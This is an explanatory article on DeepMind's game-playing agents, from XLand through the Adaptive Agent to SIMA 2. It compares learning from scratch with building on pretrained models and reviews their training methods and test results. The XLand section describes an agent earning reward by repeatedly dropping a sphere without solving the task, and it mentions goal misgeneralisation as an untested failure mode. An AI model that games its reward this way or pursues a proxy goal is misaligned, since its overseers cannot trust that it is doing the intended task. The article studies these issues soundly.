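# Game agents between learning from nothing and building on pretrained models: XLand, the Adaptive Agent, Gato and SIMA

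## What separates an agent that learns from nothing from one built on a pretrained model?

Game-playing agents are programs that observe a game, usually through its screen images, and choose actions in it. Researchers have used them to study machine learning since the 1950s, and for most of that time they built a separate program for each game. Between 2021 and 2025, DeepMind (Google DeepMind since 2023) built a series of agents that act in many games and receive a description of their current task as an input. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) introduced the XLand agents, which play games with coloured blocks and balls in computer-generated 3D arenas. *A Generalist Agent* (Reed, Żołna and colleagues, 2022) presented Gato, a single network that plays Atari games, captions images and stacks blocks with a robot arm. *Human-Timescale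 Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team, 2023) described the Adaptive Agent, which discovers the hidden rules of a new task by trial and error. *Scaling Instructable Agents Across Many Simulated Worlds* (Abi Raad, Ahuja and colleagues, 2024) moved to commercial video games with SIMA, the Scalable Instructable Multiworld Agent, which carries out short written instructions. *SIMA 2* (Google DeepMind's SIMA Team, 2025) described its successor, which is built around Gemini, Google's general-purpose model for text and images. SIMA 2 appears to be the latest agent in the series, because the site menu on Google DeepMind's page for *Genie 4*, a newer model that generates explorable worlds, still lists it as the SIMA agent.

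DeepMind started the XLand agents as networks with random weights, but built SIMA 2 on a model already trained on a vast amount of text and images. SIMA 2 can handle far more varied instructions. It is hard to tell how much of this is due to pretraining, because DeepMind also changed much else, including the training method, the size of the networks, the worlds and the tests.

### Policies, rewards and demonstrations

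An agent's policy is the learned mapping from what it observes to what it does. In all these systems, a neural network computes the policy by taking in images and other observations and outputting a probability for each possible action. The probability of action $a_t$ at step $t$, after observations $o_1$ to $o_t$, is written $\pi(a_t \mid o_1,\dots,o_t)$. Training adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, until the probabilities are useful.

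Reinforcement learning does this with a reward, a number that the environment returns as the agent acts. The algorithm changes the weights so as to raise the expected sum of future rewards,

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big],$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Nobody demonstrates the task. A designer writes the rule that pays out reward, and the agent has to come upon the rewarded behaviour by acting.

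Behavioural cloning learns from demonstrations rather than rewards. The training data record what a player saw and which action the player took, and the algorithm trains the policy to give the recorded actions higher probability by maximising $\sum_t \log \pi(a_t \mid o_1,\dots,o_t)$. Every recorded step therefore provides a training signal, whereas a reward may come only after hundreds of steps. However, a person or another program must already be able to do the task, and the policy copies the demonstrators' errors along with their skill.

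Either method can begin from random weights or from a pretrained model. Pretraining is earlier training on large general data, such as internet text and images, that developers reuse for a new purpose. They may reuse only part of a model, such as an encoder that turns an image into a list of useful features, and attach it to a policy with random initial weights. Or they may take an entire model and continue training it on examples of the desired output, which is called supervised fine-tuning. The opposite extreme is tabula rasa reinforcement learning, in which the network starts with random weights, uses no human data or pretrained parts, and receives reward as its only outside feedback.

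### Going to the campfire

The SIMA Team give "Go to the campfire" as a typical instruction for the first SIMA agent. Suppose the character is standing in the woods with the fire somewhere behind it.

An agent that learns from nothing starts with almost none of the knowledge this task requires. It presses keys at random. It receives the image as a grid of colour values, with nothing to separate a fire from a tree trunk or the ground from the sky. During training, it has to learn that one control turns the view and another moves the body, that certain patches of colour are objects, that the goal input affects reward, and that this goal refers to the orange flickering thing, not the grey heap beside it. Its only guidance is a reward for reaching the target, and a character that wanders at random may hardly ever get there.

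An agent trained on recordings of people walking to campfires doesn't have to search for the right actions, because each frame comes with the key that the player pressed. But a randomly initialised network still has to learn from those recordings what a campfire looks like and which word refers to it. Abi Raad and colleagues gave the first SIMA agent a partial head start with two pretrained vision models, one trained to match images with text and the other to predict video. They trained its language encoding from scratch, however, which according to *SIMA 2* limited the agent to the vocabulary of the annotated gameplay it had learned from.

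SIMA 2 starts out knowing both words and what the things they name look like. Told to go to the house coloured like a ripe tomato, it generates a line of text identifying the red house down the street and walks there, and the gameplay data did not need to include tomatoes for this to work. The base model lacks control skills because it learned from static material and had no practice in turning "the fire is behind me" into mouse movements. Most of the fine-tuning data is recorded human play, which mainly teaches those skills. Google DeepMind's *SIMA 2* (2025), the public announcement of the agent, includes a pair of videos in which both SIMA agents are told to "Find a campfire" in ASKA, a Viking survival game that neither had trained on. SIMA 2 succeeds, while the first agent only tries to. The videos show one selected example, so they illustrate the difference between the agents but do not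 measure it.

Such a trial is zero-shot, meaning the agent faces a task or world it hasn't trained on. ASKA is a held-out environment, which the developers kept out of training and used only for testing. Held-out tests vary a lot in how much is new to the agent. Most of SIMA 2's tests start from saved game states absent from the training data, but in games whose menus, maps and items the agent has met before. Only a few use entirely new games. In XLand, the test games and arenas are new combinations, but the controls, the physics and the set of shapes and colours stay the same. If the agent is built on a pretrained model, a game absent from its gameplay data may still appear widely in the internet text and images used to train that model. Minecraft, another of SIMA 2's test games, is an obvious example.

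Transfer is a broader term than zero-shot performance. It means that training on some tasks improves performance or speeds up learning on another, and it can occur even when zero-shot performance is poor.

### From fixed goals to instructions

The best-known game agents of the 2010s could not take instructions. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, received a position and chose a move, and its training rewarded winning. A user could not ask it to play for a draw or to lose as fast as possible. The reward rule defined the goal during training, and afterwards the goal was encoded only in the weights, so a new goal required a new reward rule and another round of training. *Generally capable agents emerge from open-ended play* (2021), DeepMind's blog post accompanying the XLand work, says that AlphaZero had to train separately on each game and that the same was true of the laboratory's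 successes on Atari and StarCraft II. Stooke and colleagues point out that many of these agents could generalise to new maps and opponents, but the goal stayed the same between training and testing, and changing it could make the agent fail completely. Reed and colleagues add that researchers often called a method general because one network design worked on many games, even though they had trained a separate set of weights for each.

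A goal-conditioned agent has one more input, a description $g$ of the current goal, so its policy becomes $\pi(a_t \mid o_1,\dots,o_t, g)$. If training uses reward, the reward rule must also depend on $g$, and the goals must vary enough that a policy that ignores $g$ scores badly.

*Grounded Language Learning in a Simulated 3D World* (Hermann, Hill and colleagues, 2017) showed that such an agent could learn to use written instructions while starting from next to nothing. One part of its network processed images and another processed words, and both started untrained. The agent moved through small rooms in DeepMind Lab, a 3D research environment, and received instructions such as "pick the pink striped ladder". The room might hold that ladder along with a plain pink ladder, a pink striped chair and a blue striped hairbrush, so no single word was enough to find the right object. The correct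 ladder gave a positive reward, and the other objects gave a negative one.

Trained on reward alone, the agent failed even the simplest test. It stood in one room with two objects, read a single word from a vocabulary of 59, and received 1 for the right object and −1 for the wrong one. After millions of episodes it had learned nothing. Hermann and colleagues then added training objectives based on the agent's own experience, chiefly predicting the next image from the current image and action, and predicting the words of the instruction from what was in view. With these the agent learned the vocabulary. The extra objectives needed no human demonstrations or outside data, so the agent still counts as trained from scratch, but the result is early evidence that a network learns little from a sparse reward before it can interpret images.

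A second experiment separated learning words from learning the skills that must come first. Hermann and colleagues taught twenty object names to agents with different prior training. An agent that already knew just two other words, "ball" and "tv", learned the new ones markedly faster than an agent starting from nothing. Its advantage came mostly from already being able to tell objects from walls and walk towards what it was looking at. This is a simple case of transfer, and a small-scale example of how pretraining is supposed to help.

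The agent could also combine words it knew. After training on about 90% of the possible pairs of colour and shape, it followed instructions built from the remaining pairs. It applied "larger" and "smaller" to unfamiliar shapes almost perfectly, and "lighter" and "darker" to unfamiliar colours less reliably, though well above chance. Harder tasks needed a sequence of lessons. An agent trained directly in a layout of two rooms and a corridor did not learn what it could learn after practice in a single room. The reported curves average the best five of sixteen training configurations, so they show how the method performed when training went well. The instructions came from fixed templates, which Abi Raad and colleagues describe as "semi-natural synthetic language", so users could not have expected the agent to follow requests typed in their own words.

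### Five agents compared

DeepMind's later agents took over the idea of a goal as input and differed in nearly everything else.

| Agent | Year | What was pretrained | Training signal | How the goal is given | Worlds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XLand agents | 2021 | Nothing | Reward | Symbolic predicates | XLand: generated 3D arenas and games |
| Gato | 2022 | No separate model; text and image data made up 14.7% of the training mix | Imitation of recorded episodes, mostly from reinforcement-learning agents | For control tasks, normally a recorded demonstration placed before the task | Atari, simulated 3D and robot tasks, a real robot arm |
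| Adaptive Agent | 2023 | Nothing | Reward, over repeated attempts at each task | Symbolic predicates | XLand 2.0, which adds rules for how objects transform |
| SIMA | 2024 | Two vision models; language trained from scratch | Imitation of human play | Free-form written instructions | More than ten 3D environments, including commercial games |
| SIMA 2 | 2025 | The whole agent, a Gemini Flash-Lite model | Imitation of human play plus synthetic examples, then reward | Free-form text, also images and dialogue | For training, seven commercial games and three research environments |

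The XLand agents and the Adaptive Agent never read ordinary language, although people often describe agents of this kind as language-conditioned. DeepMind's blog post refers to a "text description" of the goal and gives examples in English, such as being near the purple cube. In the paper, the goal is a logical formula over statements that are either true or false of the world, such as near(purple sphere, opponent), and the network receives an encoding of that formula. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* calls the notation a synthetic language. The notation has no synonyms or vague requests, and its set of relations and objects is small and fixed. An XLand agent that satisfies an unfamiliar formula has generalised over combinations of known parts, as the agent of Hermann and colleagues did with colours and shapes. This is not evidence that it would understand "campfire"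 or "go and warm up".

Neither Gato nor the first SIMA agent learned to follow instructions by being rewarded for it, though the label suggests that too. Reed and colleagues trained Gato purely by supervised learning on recorded episodes of other agents. Reward influenced Gato indirectly, since most of those agents had learned by reinforcement and Reed and colleagues favoured episodes that scored at least 80% of the expert level. Abi Raad and colleagues trained the SIMA agent to imitate people for practical reasons. Commercial games provide no reward signal for arbitrary instructions, and each running copy of a game needs its own graphics processor, which rules out the thousands of parallel copies that reinforcement learning often relies on.

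The agents differ in at least two ways, how much pretrained knowledge they have and whether they learn from reward or imitation. The XLand agents and the Adaptive Agent have no pretrained knowledge and learn from reward, although the Adaptive Agent spends its first four billion training steps partly imitating a smaller teacher network, which had itself learned from scratch by reward. Gato learns by imitation, with a little general knowledge mixed into the same training run. SIMA has pretrained vision and learns by imitation, while SIMA 2 is pretrained throughout and learns first by imitation and then from reward. An XLand agent and SIMA therefore differ in both ways. SIMA 2 adds reinforcement learning as well as a language model, so comparing it with SIMA doesn't isolate the effect of the language model.

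Varied training tasks can evidently produce some of the generalisation usually credited to pretraining, at least within one family of worlds. The XLand agents started from scratch, yet Stooke and colleagues found that they could play versions of hide and seek and capture the flag that had been kept out of training. The SIMA Team contrast SIMA 2's broad generalisation with the brittleness of the first "from-scratch" agents, and they present pretrained components as the answer. But the studies they cite for that brittleness date from 2017 and concern agents with narrow training.

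The two axes matter for AI safety because writers often take evidence from agents trained from nothing by reward and apply it to language models, which developers pretrain on human text before using reinforcement learning. DeepMind's agents lie between those cases. If an agent's tendency to pursue a goal, or to pursue the wrong one, depends on where its knowledge came from as well as on how it was rewarded, findings from one end of the range may not hold at the other.

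## How general did agents become in XLand without pretrained knowledge?

The XLand agents learned everything, including how to see, inside one simulated environment. After training on about 700,000 games, they could earn some reward in nearly all of the thousands of new tasks DeepMind tested them on. But every game used the same physics, controls and small vocabulary of goals, and an agent could earn some reward by succeeding for only a moment in a two-minute episode. How general the agents were depends largely on how Stooke and colleagues built the space of tasks, which determined how test tasks could differ from training tasks.

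### Worlds, goals and co-players

A task in XLand combines a world, a goal for each player and the policies of the co-players. The world is the starting state of a walled arena, with floors at different heights, ramps between them, and movable cubes, spheres, pyramids and slabs in black, purple or yellow. Each player carries one of two gadgets. One freezes an object for five seconds, and the other removes an object or a player for three seconds and returns it to where it started. Each test game has two or three players, and an agent receives its own goal but not the other players' goals.

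The definition includes co-players because they change what the agent should do. Suppose the goal is to hold a purple sphere or a yellow sphere. If a co-player carries away the purple one, the agent should go for the yellow one. If the co-player tags the agent on sight, the agent may do better to hide or tag it first.

A goal combines true-or-false predicates, which use four relations (near, on, see and hold) and their negations. Predicates joined by "and" form an option, and options joined by "or" form a goal. If $\phi_{ij}(s)$ is 1 when the $j$-th predicate of option $i$ is true in state $s$ and 0 otherwise, the reward is

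$$r_g(s)=\max_i\Big[\min_j \phi_{ij}(s)\Big].$$

The minimum is 1 only when every predicate in an option is true, and the maximum is 1 when at least one option has all its predicates true. The agent receives this reward at every step of a 900-step episode, so its undiscounted score is the number of steps on which its goal was met.

In one of the simplest games, player 1 has to hold the yellow sphere and player 2 has to be near the yellow pyramid. Two predicates give four possible combinations:

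| Player 1 holds the sphere | Player 2 is near the pyramid | Reward to player 1 | Reward to player 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0 | 0 |
| Yes | No | 1 | 0 |
| No | Yes | 0 | 1 |
| Yes | Yes | 1 | 1 |

Stooke and colleagues define exploration difficulty as the share of combinations in which nobody earns a reward, which here is 1/4. Competitiveness is the share of the remaining combinations in which some players earn a reward and others do not. Two of the three remaining rows meet this condition, so it is 2/3. In hide and seek, both goals depend on whether the seeker sees the hider, so exactly one player earns a reward at any moment. The exploration difficulty is therefore 0 and the competitiveness is 1.

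These measures treat every combination as equally easy to reach, but some are physically harder to reach than others. One test task requires the black cube and the yellow cube each to be near the purple cube but not near each other. One of the eight combinations of these three predicates satisfies the goal, but very few of the ways to place three cubes in a large room do, because the cubes have to stand roughly in a line with the purple one in the middle.

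### A vast and smooth space

XLand has 212 predicates. For goals with three options of three predicates each, drawn from a set of about 200, Stooke and colleagues estimate that there are more than $10^{18}$ different goals and more than $10^{37}$ two-player games. They also estimate more than $10^{16}$ possible layouts for a world of nine by nine tiles. An agent can encounter only a tiny fraction of these games in training, so it can't succeed by memorising them. However, much of the number comes from recombining the same elements; for example, a game about a yellow sphere and the same game about a purple sphere count as two.

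Stooke and colleagues also claim that the space is smooth, meaning that a small change to a game makes a small change to its character. They measure the distance between two goals as the share of predicate combinations on which the rewards differ. For example, the rewards for "hold the sphere" and "hold the sphere and be near the pyramid" differ in only one of four combinations, when the player holds the sphere away from the pyramid, so the distance is 1/4. Exploration difficulty rises from 1/2 for the first goal to 3/4 for the second, also by 1/4, and in general it can't change by more than the distance. They prove similar bounds for competitiveness, and find a similar pattern when they move tiles in worlds and measure the effect on path lengths. Smoothness matters for training because it allows the tasks to get harder in small steps.

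However, the bounds apply to summary measures of a game, not to the behaviour needed to win it. Removing the only ramp to a platform changes just one tile, but the player then has to build a ramp instead of walking up one. DeepMind counts it as an advantage of XLand that small changes to the environment can greatly change the challenge. The proofs therefore show that, by these measures, a curriculum could move gradually through the space of games, but only experiments can establish whether skill at one game carries over to its neighbours.

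### A network that attends to its goal

At each step the agent receives a colour image of 96 by 72 pixels, a few readings about its own movement and the object it is holding, and its goal as a small matrix of codes. The agent never receives the reward as an input, so it has to work out from the image whether it has succeeded.

A recurrent network, which carries a running summary from one step to the next, processes the images without access to the goal. The goal-attention module, called GOAT, then uses the goal to pick out the relevant parts of that summary. It does this once for the whole goal and once for each option, and each time it estimates the future reward. The design relies on a fact about ideal play. If $V^*$ is the best achievable score and $\hat g_i$ is the goal reduced to option $i$, then

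$$V^*(g)\ \ge\ \max_i V^*(\hat g_i),$$

because a player with several ways to earn reward can always stick to one of them. When the network's estimate for a single option exceeds its estimate for the whole goal, the module shifts the agent towards acting as if that option were the goal. In the trained agent, the estimates obeyed the inequality about 90% of the time.

Keeping the goal out of the recurrent network may also explain how well the agent coped when its goal changed during play, which never happened in training. Stooke and colleagues ran 500 simple tasks in which they replaced the goal a third of the way through a lengthened episode. The agent scored almost exactly as well as one whose memory they had reset at the switch.

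Another part of the network learns to predict whether the predicates in the goal are currently true, and the simulator computes the correct answers for training. So besides reward, these agents get direct feedback on what "near" and "on" look like. Like the prediction tasks that Hermann and colleagues added, this feedback may matter a good deal, but Stooke and colleagues did not test the agent without it.

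The network is tiny by current standards. The LessWrong discussion of DeepMind's post includes two outside estimates. Marius Hobbhahn estimated that the network has 3.5 million parameters, and Anson Ho estimated that the whole training process took $7.8\times10^{22}$ arithmetic operations. Ho's figure is rough because it relies on a guess that each population contained 32 agents.

### Tasks that change with the agent

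In so large a space, most tasks teach a given agent nothing. A beginner never earns a reward on the hard ones, and an expert has nothing left to learn on the easy ones. Stooke and colleagues therefore filter tasks during training, which they call dynamic task generation. A generator proposes a task, and both the agent and a policy that presses buttons at random play it ten times. The task enters training only if

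- the agent rarely scores high on it,
- the agent usually does clearly better than random play, and
- random play scores poorly.

The paper's example thresholds would reject any task on which the agent ever scores above 450, and any on which it fails to beat random play by at least 2 points in all ten attempts. As the agent improves, different tasks pass the filter.

The right thresholds also change over time, so DeepMind trains a population of agents, each with its own thresholds and learning rate. The system periodically compares the agents. If one clearly outperforms another, the system copies its weights and settings to the weaker agent, making small random changes to the settings.

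Average reward is a poor way to compare agents across thousands of games. Some games can give reward on nearly all 900 steps and others on only a few, so the first kind would dominate the average. Stooke and colleagues divide the agent's score on each game by an estimate of the best possible score, which they take from the strongest mixture of agents trained so far. They then compute percentiles of these normalised scores, from the worst game up to the median. If the 10th percentile is 80%, the agent reaches at least 80% of the estimated best score in nine games out of ten. To count as better, an agent must do at least as well at every percentile and strictly better at one, so it can't make up for failing many games by excelling at a few. In practice, they compare agents in the training population at the 10th, 20th and 50th percentiles.

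DeepMind repeated the process for five generations. The first two practised exploration through "self reward-play", in which the goal flips to its opposite once the agent achieves it. An agent that has put a cube on the blue floor is next rewarded for getting it off again, which encourages it to keep changing things. Under the ordinary reward, an agent that can't observe its reward may lose it by touching anything, so it learns to leave things alone. Later generations trained on the ordinary reward.

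Each new generation started with fresh networks, but for the first four billion steps training also pulled their action probabilities towards those of the previous generation's best agent, a method called distillation. The best agents from earlier generations also joined the pool of co-players, so the opposition grew stronger. After two generations the best agent earned some reward in 91% of test tasks, but its 10th-percentile score was only 23%. By the fifth generation these figures were 95% and 82%, and the median score was 112%. Scores are relative to reference agents that DeepMind had also trained, not to people or perfect play, so a median above 100% means that the agent outscored those reference agents.

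### What each part contributed

Reinforcement learning on a fixed distribution of tasks did not work. In an early-training ablation, agents starting from scratch with the full method earned some reward in 84% of tasks after 16 billion steps. Performance fell significantly as Stooke and colleagues removed dynamic task generation and then the two components of self reward-play. With all three removed, the agent learned no meaningful policy, probably because random behaviour almost never satisfies a goal with several predicates, so an agent facing unfiltered tasks has almost no reward to learn from.

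They ran a second ablation under conditions like those of the third generation, with a teacher to imitate at first and 20 billion steps of training. They judged the agents by their 10th-percentile score:

| Change to the full method | Effect on the 10th-percentile score |
|---|---|
| Replace the evolving population with eight agents on fixed settings | About 20% lower |
| Also replace the goal-attention network with a simpler one | About another 30% lower |
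| Remove only dynamic task generation | About 65% lower |

The choice of tasks therefore mattered more than the special network. The new generations helped too. The fifth did better than the fourth even when the researchers trained the fourth for just as long.

None of these ablations reduces the variety of games, so they show that the order in which an agent meets a huge range of tasks matters, but not how many different tasks it needs in order to generalise. Rohin Shah, in *Building agents that know how to experiment* (2021), an issue of his Alignment Newsletter, argues that variety is what counts. He says a network trained only to approach yellow pyramids can specialise in yellow, while one trained on pyramids of many colours has to learn a rule that works for any colour. He cites an earlier hide-and-seek project whose agents always had the same goals and couldn't be fine-tuned quickly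 to new tasks. The two projects differed in much besides variety, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

### Results on new games

Each agent in the final generation trained on 3.4 million different tasks in about 4,000 worlds. Its training lasted 200 billion steps, or roughly 850 years of play at XLand's normal speed.

The main test used 1,678 pairs of a world and a game, each with seven different co-players, for a total of 11,746 tasks. The training generator rejected any world or game that matched one in the test set, including games that matched after swapping colours. As described, this rule still allows a training game to differ from a test game by only one predicate. The agent scored nothing on about 5% of the tasks. In one arena, a physics bug had put the object out of reach. The other zero-scoring tasks all required the agent to make an opponent hold something or stand on a particular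 floor, which even a person could not do against an unwilling opponent. Stooke and colleagues conclude that the agent "participates" in every test task that a human can solve.

Participation is a low standard, since an agent needs just one rewarded step out of 900. In a task called Stop Rolling, a sphere starts at the top of a slope, and the agent earns reward while the sphere is neither on the bottom floor nor in the agent's grip. The best fourth-generation agent kept lifting the sphere and dropping it, earning reward during the brief falls. It participated without solving the problem. The fifth-generation agent threw the sphere uphill, blocked its path with its body, and often wedged it against a wall for the rest of the episode. The percentile scores reflect this difference, so they are better evidence of competence, even though they are measured against DeepMind's own agents.

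The claim about humanly solvable tasks also covers only the computer-generated test set. Stooke and colleagues wrote 42 further tasks by hand, and the agent never scored on six of them. At least one of the six is solvable, because the same agent learned it later with extra training. The final agent averaged 585 points over the whole set, against an upper limit of 900.

This hand-written set includes hide-and-seek and capture the flag. As a seeker, the fourth-generation agent searched until it found the hider and then stood still, so it lost sight of the hider when it moved. The fifth-generation agent followed the hider closely. As a hider, the fifth-generation agent moved away from the seeker and often went up a ramp to the far side of a platform. In capture the flag, both agents could reach the opponent's cube, but only the fifth-generation agent usually brought it back to its own base.

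These games were new to the agents, but parts of them had appeared in training. Training never included hide and seek, for example, but it did include games in which the agent had to see the other player while that player pursued a different goal. Stooke and colleagues think the skill developed from such games. They took 13 versions of the final agent, saved at different points in training, and had every pair play hide and seek in 1,000 worlds. Later versions were better at both hiding and seeking.

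### Trial and error, ramps and changes of plan

Stooke and colleagues also describe three episodes in detail. In one, the agent could earn reward in three ways, including by putting a black pyramid on an orange floor or near a yellow sphere. It was carrying the pyramid towards the floor when the sphere came into view. Its internal estimate for the sphere option then rose sharply, and it took the pyramid to the sphere instead. The goal-attention network computes a separate estimate for each option, so the change of plan is visible in the estimates.

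In the puzzle with three cubes, the agent pushed the cubes together, turned to look at them, and kept rearranging them until, after about 50 seconds, it found a correct arrangement and stopped. It received no signal of success while playing, so it must have recognised the correct arrangement by sight. Stooke and colleagues could also predict from the network's activity, with at least 80% balanced accuracy, whether the agent was in a rewarding state. This is evidence that the agent relates what it sees to its goal, but it is less surprising given that training explicitly taught the network to classify the predicates in the goal.

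In the third episode, which has attracted the most attention, the agent had to reach a purple pyramid on a platform with no ramp. The world generator never produced this situation in training. The agent threw objects around until a slab landed with one edge on the platform, then froze the slab in place and walked up. It may have been trying to build a ramp, or it may throw things about when nothing else works and use whatever results. DeepMind says that its agents' behaviours in general "often appear to be accidental" but occur consistently.

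How reliably the agents build ramps is unclear. A LessWrong post, *Did they or didn't they learn tool use?*, points out that DeepMind's videos show agents building and climbing ramps in several cases, while the paper's list of hand-written tasks records no reward for "Tool Use Climb 1", in which the agent must use objects to reach a higher floor. A chart in DeepMind's blog post does show some reward for a task labelled "tool use". The LessWrong post's guess is that the agent sometimes manages one ramp but fails when it needs several, which fits the failures that Stooke and colleagues report. The videos show that the agent can build a ramp in a situation new to it, but not that it can do so reliably.

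The agent's failures reflect gaps in its training. In one task, it had to bridge a chasm to reach an object, but it fell in and could not get out. The generator had excluded inescapable areas, so the agent had never had a reason to avoid them. In another task, it had to lead a co-player, programmed to follow it, onto a certain floor. It experimented readily with objects but never tested how the co-player would react to its movements.

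### Fine-tuning

If the agents had learned skills of general use, those skills should also speed up learning on tasks they couldn't yet do well. Stooke and colleagues took a number of the hand-written tasks and trained the agent on each for another 100 million steps. They gave a randomly initialised agent the same amount of training. Measured against the upper limit of 900 points, the results were:

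| Agent | Share of the maximum |
|---|---|
| Trained from scratch for 100 million steps | 9% |
| XLand agent, zero-shot | 39% |
| XLand agent after 100 million more steps | 77% |

On most of these tasks, the agent trained from scratch never scored. The fine-tuned agent did better on every task than it had before fine-tuning, and it learned to lead its co-player, which follows it, to the right floor.

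This is strong evidence of transfer within XLand. It also shows that broad reinforcement learning can supply the perception and basic skills that later training builds on, a role usually filled by pretraining on text and images. But the comparison leaves out the XLand agent's earlier training, which ran for 200 billion steps in its last generation alone, 2,000 times as many as the agent trained from scratch received. Neither agent had dynamic task generation during the 100 million steps, and earlier ablations had shown that untrained agents need it badly. Those 100 million steps took about 30 minutes on DeepMind's hardware but amount to some five months of play at normal speed.

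### How far the generality reaches

Opinions divided as soon as DeepMind published the work in July 2021. In a LessWrong thread on the announcement, the poster called the agents "the GPT-1 of agent/goal-directed AGI", meaning an early proof of concept that larger networks and longer training would turn into something powerful. Chris Nicholson, head of the AI company Pathmind, also saw progress towards general intelligence. In *Is DeepMind's new reinforcement learning system a step toward general AI?* (TechTalks, 2021), he said that one agent had learned to reach many goals and that skills learned for one could be used for another. In the same article, Sathyanaraya Raghavachary, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, dismissed XLand as "more of the same" and argued that agents that really understood their tasks wouldn't have needed 200 billion steps. His objection conflates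 what an agent can do after training with how much training it needed. An agent that starts out unable to tell a cube from a wall will need a great deal of experience, however well it eventually understands its tasks.

A commenter in the LessWrong thread objected more precisely that the laws of physics never changed, that goals could only combine fixed statements with "and", "or" and "not", and that the agent often tried things at random until something worked. The original poster replied that humans, too, evolved under one set of physical laws. The critic answered that the work is interesting only for what the agent can do without vast amounts of training data, so anything that training repeated billions of times can't count towards its generality. This seems the right standard for reading the test results. By it, the agents generalised to new arrangements of floors and objects, new combinations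 of predicates and some unfamiliar opponents. No test included new controls, new kinds of object or new relations, so the results don't show whether the agents could generalise to those.

Shah, who worked at DeepMind but was giving his personal view, predicted that the agents would fail on any goal that the predicate language could not express, and in any environment that did not look very much like XLand. The language can express his example of such a goal, "move all the pyramids near each other", by joining three "near" predicates with "and", because the test worlds contain exactly three pyramids. Goals that depend on the past, such as touching the purple cube and then returning to the start, are better examples. The language cannot express them because XLand's reward depends only on the current state.

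Another commenter in the thread expected the opposite of Shah's second prediction, arguing that fine-tuning the agents in a different physical environment would probably be easier than starting again because they already had useful strategies. Stooke and colleagues ran no experiment outside XLand that could decide between the two predictions. Their tests also did not distinguish an agent that pursues its stated goal from one that pursues something that usually coincides with that goal, a failure called goal misgeneralisation.

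## How does the Adaptive Agent work out a new task within minutes?

The XLand agents could rely on objects behaving the same way in every game, but the Adaptive Agent can't. In its tasks, objects may turn into other objects or vanish when they meet. The rules for this change from task to task, and the agent often can't see them. It discovers them by experimenting over several short attempts at the same task, and its later attempts go better. Its weights stay fixed throughout, so the improvement comes entirely from what it holds in memory. This is in-context adaptation, whereas SIMA 2 improves itself through further training. DeepMind produced this ability with reward and no text, but tested it only on tasks from the same designed family as the training tasks.

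### Several attempts, one memory

The Adaptive Agent is trained with meta-reinforcement learning, which is reinforcement learning over many tasks that rewards the agent for learning each new one quickly. In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, each attempt at a task is called a trial and lasts 10 to 40 seconds, or 75 to 300 steps. After each trial, the simulator resets the world to its starting state, except for the direction the agent faces. During training, an episode consists of one to six trials of the same task. The agent's memory carries over between trials and resets only when the episode ends.

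Training raises the expected reward of the whole episode,

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{j=1}^{k}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\gamma^{(j-1)T+t}\,r_{j,t}\Big],$$

where $k$ is the number of trials, $T$ is the number of steps in each, and $r_{j,t}$ is the reward at step $t$ of trial $j$. The discount $\gamma$ runs on across the boundary between trials, so an action in the first trial gets credit for reward that it makes possible in the second. Because the tasks keep changing, the weights can't simply store solutions. They have to encode a way of finding solutions, including what to do differently after a failure.

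One of DeepMind's test tasks, 3 Spheres Jumbled, shows how much memory helps. The agent creates the object it needs by picking up the right one of three spheres, and it has time to reach only one sphere per trial. An agent without memory would succeed in two out of six trials on average. An agent that remembers its failures can succeed with probability 1/3 in the first trial, 2/3 in the second and 1 from then on, for an average of five out of six.

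In that task the agent loses no reward by exploring, since it has to guess anyway. The training objective could also favour giving up a likely reward now to learn something that secures a larger one later, but there is no sign that the agent learned to do this. It receives the number of remaining trials as an input, yet its first-trial scores were almost identical in episodes of one trial and episodes of eight. If it had sacrificed early reward for information, it should have scored lower at the start of the longer episodes. The Adaptive Agents Team suggests that such sacrifices may not be worthwhile in these tasks, or that training may have discouraged them by counting reward from every trial and discounting the later ones. The agent seems to explore by looking for reward and remembering what it comes across on the way.

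### What the agent sees and what stays hidden

At each step the agent receives a small colour image, its goal, its own last action and some readings about the object it is holding. Unlike the XLand agents, it also receives the reward from the previous step, so it can tell when something has worked. It also receives the time left in the trial and the time until the final trial. The goals are simpler than in the original XLand. Each is a single relation, such as holding a black cube, or its negation.

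The extended environment, XLand 2.0, adds production rules. A rule has a condition and a list of objects. When the condition becomes true, the objects named in it disappear and the listed objects appear. A rule might, for instance, turn a yellow sphere and a black cube into a purple cube when they come near each other. The agent receives a coded description of the rules, but the task can mask it in three ways:

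- It can mask a whole rule, so that the agent knows only that a rule exists.
- It can mask one object wherever that object occurs in the rules.
- It can mask the relation in a condition, so that the agent knows which objects matter but not what they have to do.

The agent always knows its goal. It has to discover how the world works, but not what counts as success.

### Wrong Pair Disappears

In a test task called Wrong Pair Disappears, the agent has to hold a black cube, but the arena contains none. The task has two production rules, both fully hidden from the agent. One creates the cube from objects in the arena, and the other destroys objects that the first one needs. The arena also has one-way drops, and the agent can't see all of it from one spot.

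In the first trial, the agent carries objects around and tries them in different combinations. If it brings the wrong pair together, the objects vanish and the trial is lost. The reset restores the objects, but the agent's memory still contains what happened. In the second trial it tries another combination, a black cube appears, and the agent picks it up. It gets a reward at every step while it holds the cube. In later trials the agent goes to the right objects more directly, so the reward starts earlier and the score keeps rising even though the puzzle is already solved.

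The order varies, since the agent sometimes happens to try the right pair first. Averaged over many runs, the final-trial score rose with the number of trials. With eight trials, it came close to the score of a copy of the agent that DeepMind had fine-tuned on the hand-written test tasks.

The project page for *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* presents four tasks that show why the agent needs such experiments. All four have the same arena, objects and number of masked rules, so they look identical to the agent at the first step, and it can tell them apart only by acting. One requires a single rule, another requires three in sequence, and a third contains two dead ends.

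### Tasks, memory and curriculum

DeepMind attributes the agent's adaptation to three ingredients, the first of which is the set of tasks it trained on. XLand 2.0 allows at least $10^{40}$ tasks, and the main training pool contained 25 billion, made by combining 50,000 worlds with 500,000 games. To build a single-player game, the generator picks a goal and then adds a chain of one to four rules that the player must trigger in order. It also adds as many as ten irrelevant objects, as well as dead-end rules that may use up something the player needs. Without the dead ends, an agent could do well by triggering every rule it came across.

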